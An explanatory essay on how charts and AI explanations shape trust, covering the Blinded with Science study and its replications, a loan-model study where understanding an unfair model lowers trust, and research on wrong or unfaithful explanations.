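*Blinded with Science*, a widely reported 2014 study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, suggests that a chart can be convincing without telling people anything new. It describes three small experiments on claims about medicines, with 61, 56 and 57 participants according to The Journalist's Resource.

In the first, everyone read about a drug said to reduce illness from 87% of people to 47%. Half also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who didn't, according to Hot Air's *A persuasive chart showing how persuasive charts are* (2014).

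Tal and Wansink argued that people associate charts with science, so they trust a claim more when it comes with a chart. They reported that the effect was stronger among people with more faith in science. Their second experiment tested whether the chart convinced people merely by repeating the information. Their third used a chemical formula instead of a chart, which also made the claim more persuasive. "Anything that looks scientific can make information you read a lot more convincing," Tal said in Newswise's *Blinded by non science*.

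But a simpler explanation for the first result is that the chart helped people notice how large the fall from 87% to 47% was. A fall that size is a good reason to believe that the drug works, so the chart would have increased their belief by informing them. The sample was also small, with about 30 people in each group, so the gap between 68% and 97% is about nine people.

Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tested whether a chart might persuade people simply by helping them understand how well a drug works. In four replications with 623 people in total, the chart seemed to help people understand this, though probably only very slightly. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less.

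These replications are stronger evidence than the original experiments because they included far more people and measured understanding as well as persuasion. They don't rule out the effect, which Dragicevic and Jansen say may appear only under specific conditions. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, a record of repeated studies, lists no other replications of the original paper.

Wansink's other work gives a further reason for caution. Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* reports that journals had retracted several of his papers for problems such as duplicated material or unreliable data. They hadn't retracted "Blinded with Science" at the time.

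There is little evidence that a chart persuades people just by looking scientific. In the chest X-ray study, doctors followed wrong advice more often when it came with written explanations than with heatmaps, so that study doesn't suggest that pictures are especially persuasive either.

### When understanding a model lowers trust

Designers often hope a clearer explanation will increase trust, which is a strange goal if the model is unfair. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning.

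The participants looked at explanations of a model that recommended whether to give people loans based on their age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, the model approved loans for 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. One of the seven scenarios participants saw compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and the model approved one and rejected the other.

In the first part of the study, 438 people each used one of six displays. They answered questions about the model's decision and about which features had influenced it. They also rated their trust in the model and said whether it seemed fair. The scores below are totals across the scenarios, so they are useful only for comparing displays.

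| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (bar chart and coloured table) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (coloured table) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| What-if charts, one per feature | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules with examples) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most with the two displays that they understood least. Across individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28, which is fairly weak. The researchers' analysis suggests that perceived bias explains the link. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

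$$0.27 \times (-2.35) \approx -0.63$$

People who understood the model trusted it less because they noticed that it treated women worse. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no clear effect on trust.

The comprehension test put the what-if charts at a slight disadvantage. Those charts show how a prediction would change, so readers had to infer the answers to questions about which features mattered most. Questions about changes might have produced a different ranking.

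The second part of the study used controlled experiments to test cause and effect. The table gives the results as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A value of about 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit values to the what-if charts | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
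| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Used a more complex display instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two results are encouraging. People who got clearer information about the biased model trusted it less, and those who saw a fairer model trusted it more. The fairer model approved men and women at similar rates and was only slightly less accurate (79.0% compared with 81.4%).

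The third result is more worrying, because the model was equally biased in both versions. The complex display added what-if charts that appeared when people moved the mouse over a feature, and the simple one removed the axes. People using the complex display noticed less bias and trusted the model more, although they understood its decisions almost as well as people using the simple one. A company could make an unfair model seem more trustworthy by changing the display, and comprehension scores would barely change.

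However, low trust doesn't always reflect good judgement. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its features included sex and age. People also trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them one, an effect ($d = 1.26$) far larger than that of any change to the display. The study measured trust through ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would have rejected the model's unfair decisions.

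It does show that a designer shouldn't choose a display because people say they trust it most. Of the six displays in the first part, the what-if charts got the highest trust rating but were the worst at revealing the bias.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

So far, the explanations have been accurate or at least consistent with the model. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, studied what happens when they aren't. Their 136 participants identified birds from photographs on their own, then answered again after seeing an AI's answer and explanation.

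The explanations were text or photos rather than charts. Half of the participants got a written description of the bird's features, and the others got three photos that were supposed to show similar birds. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong if it didn't fit the species the AI had named. For example, one text described a cerulean warbler as having a grey head, which the species doesn't have.

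Each person saw 12 birds, three for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong explanation. The AI was therefore right half the time. The 53 less experienced participants did worse when the explanations were wrong:

| Final accuracy of less experienced participants | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Example photos | 49.3% | 36.7% |

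But the researchers' main analysis found no clear overall effect of wrong explanations on accuracy, so these gaps are only suggestive. Wrong explanations made people less likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right, but more likely to keep their own correct answers when it was wrong. These opposing effects may partly explain why there was no clear effect overall.

The photos had the second effect on experienced birders. When they had named the bird correctly and the AI then gave the wrong species, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photos were wrong, but only 29% of the time if all three photos matched the AI's mistake. A consistent explanation made the wrong answer more convincing, much as coloured facts helped wrong chatbot answers pass as right.

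Wrong explanations may also have lasting effects. *Don't Be Fooled*, a related study with 160 people, found that when correct advice came with a wrong explanation, people learned faulty reasoning, which then made them worse at the task.

The birders could at least compare an explanation with what they knew about birds. An unfaithful explanation may give readers nothing to notice. Suppose a heatmap gives "spotless" most of the credit for a favourable hotel score, but deleting words and rerunning the model gives a different result:

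| Word | Score in the heatmap | Fall in the model's score without the word |
|---|---|---|
| spotless | 30 points | 2 points |
| staff | 0 points | 28 points |

Both columns add up to 30, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem. A waterfall plot of the heatmap's scores would still end at the right prediction. Deleting a word is only one way to measure its influence, but such a large disagreement is a good reason to distrust the heatmap.

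Redrawing the heatmap can't solve this, because any chart of the scores depends only on the scores:

$$\text{picture} = \text{drawing rule}(\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots, \phi_n)$$

If the method gives "spotless" 30 points and "staff" none, no colours, bars or sentence based on those scores will show that the model relied on "staff". Better colours or a clearer axis would only help readers learn the wrong scores more accurately, so they could get full marks on a comprehension test and still be wrong about the model.

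Someone could also exploit this. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* describes work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who constructed explanations that made an unfair model look fair. Readers could fully understand a chart of such an explanation and still have no way to discover the bias. Given the loan study's results, they would probably trust the model more.

Developers have to address this problem before they draw the chart, because readers who have only the finished chart can't test the explanation or change the model. A developer can delete the words or features with the highest scores and check whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. For some tasks, a developer can instead use a model simple enough to explain directly, such as a small decision tree.
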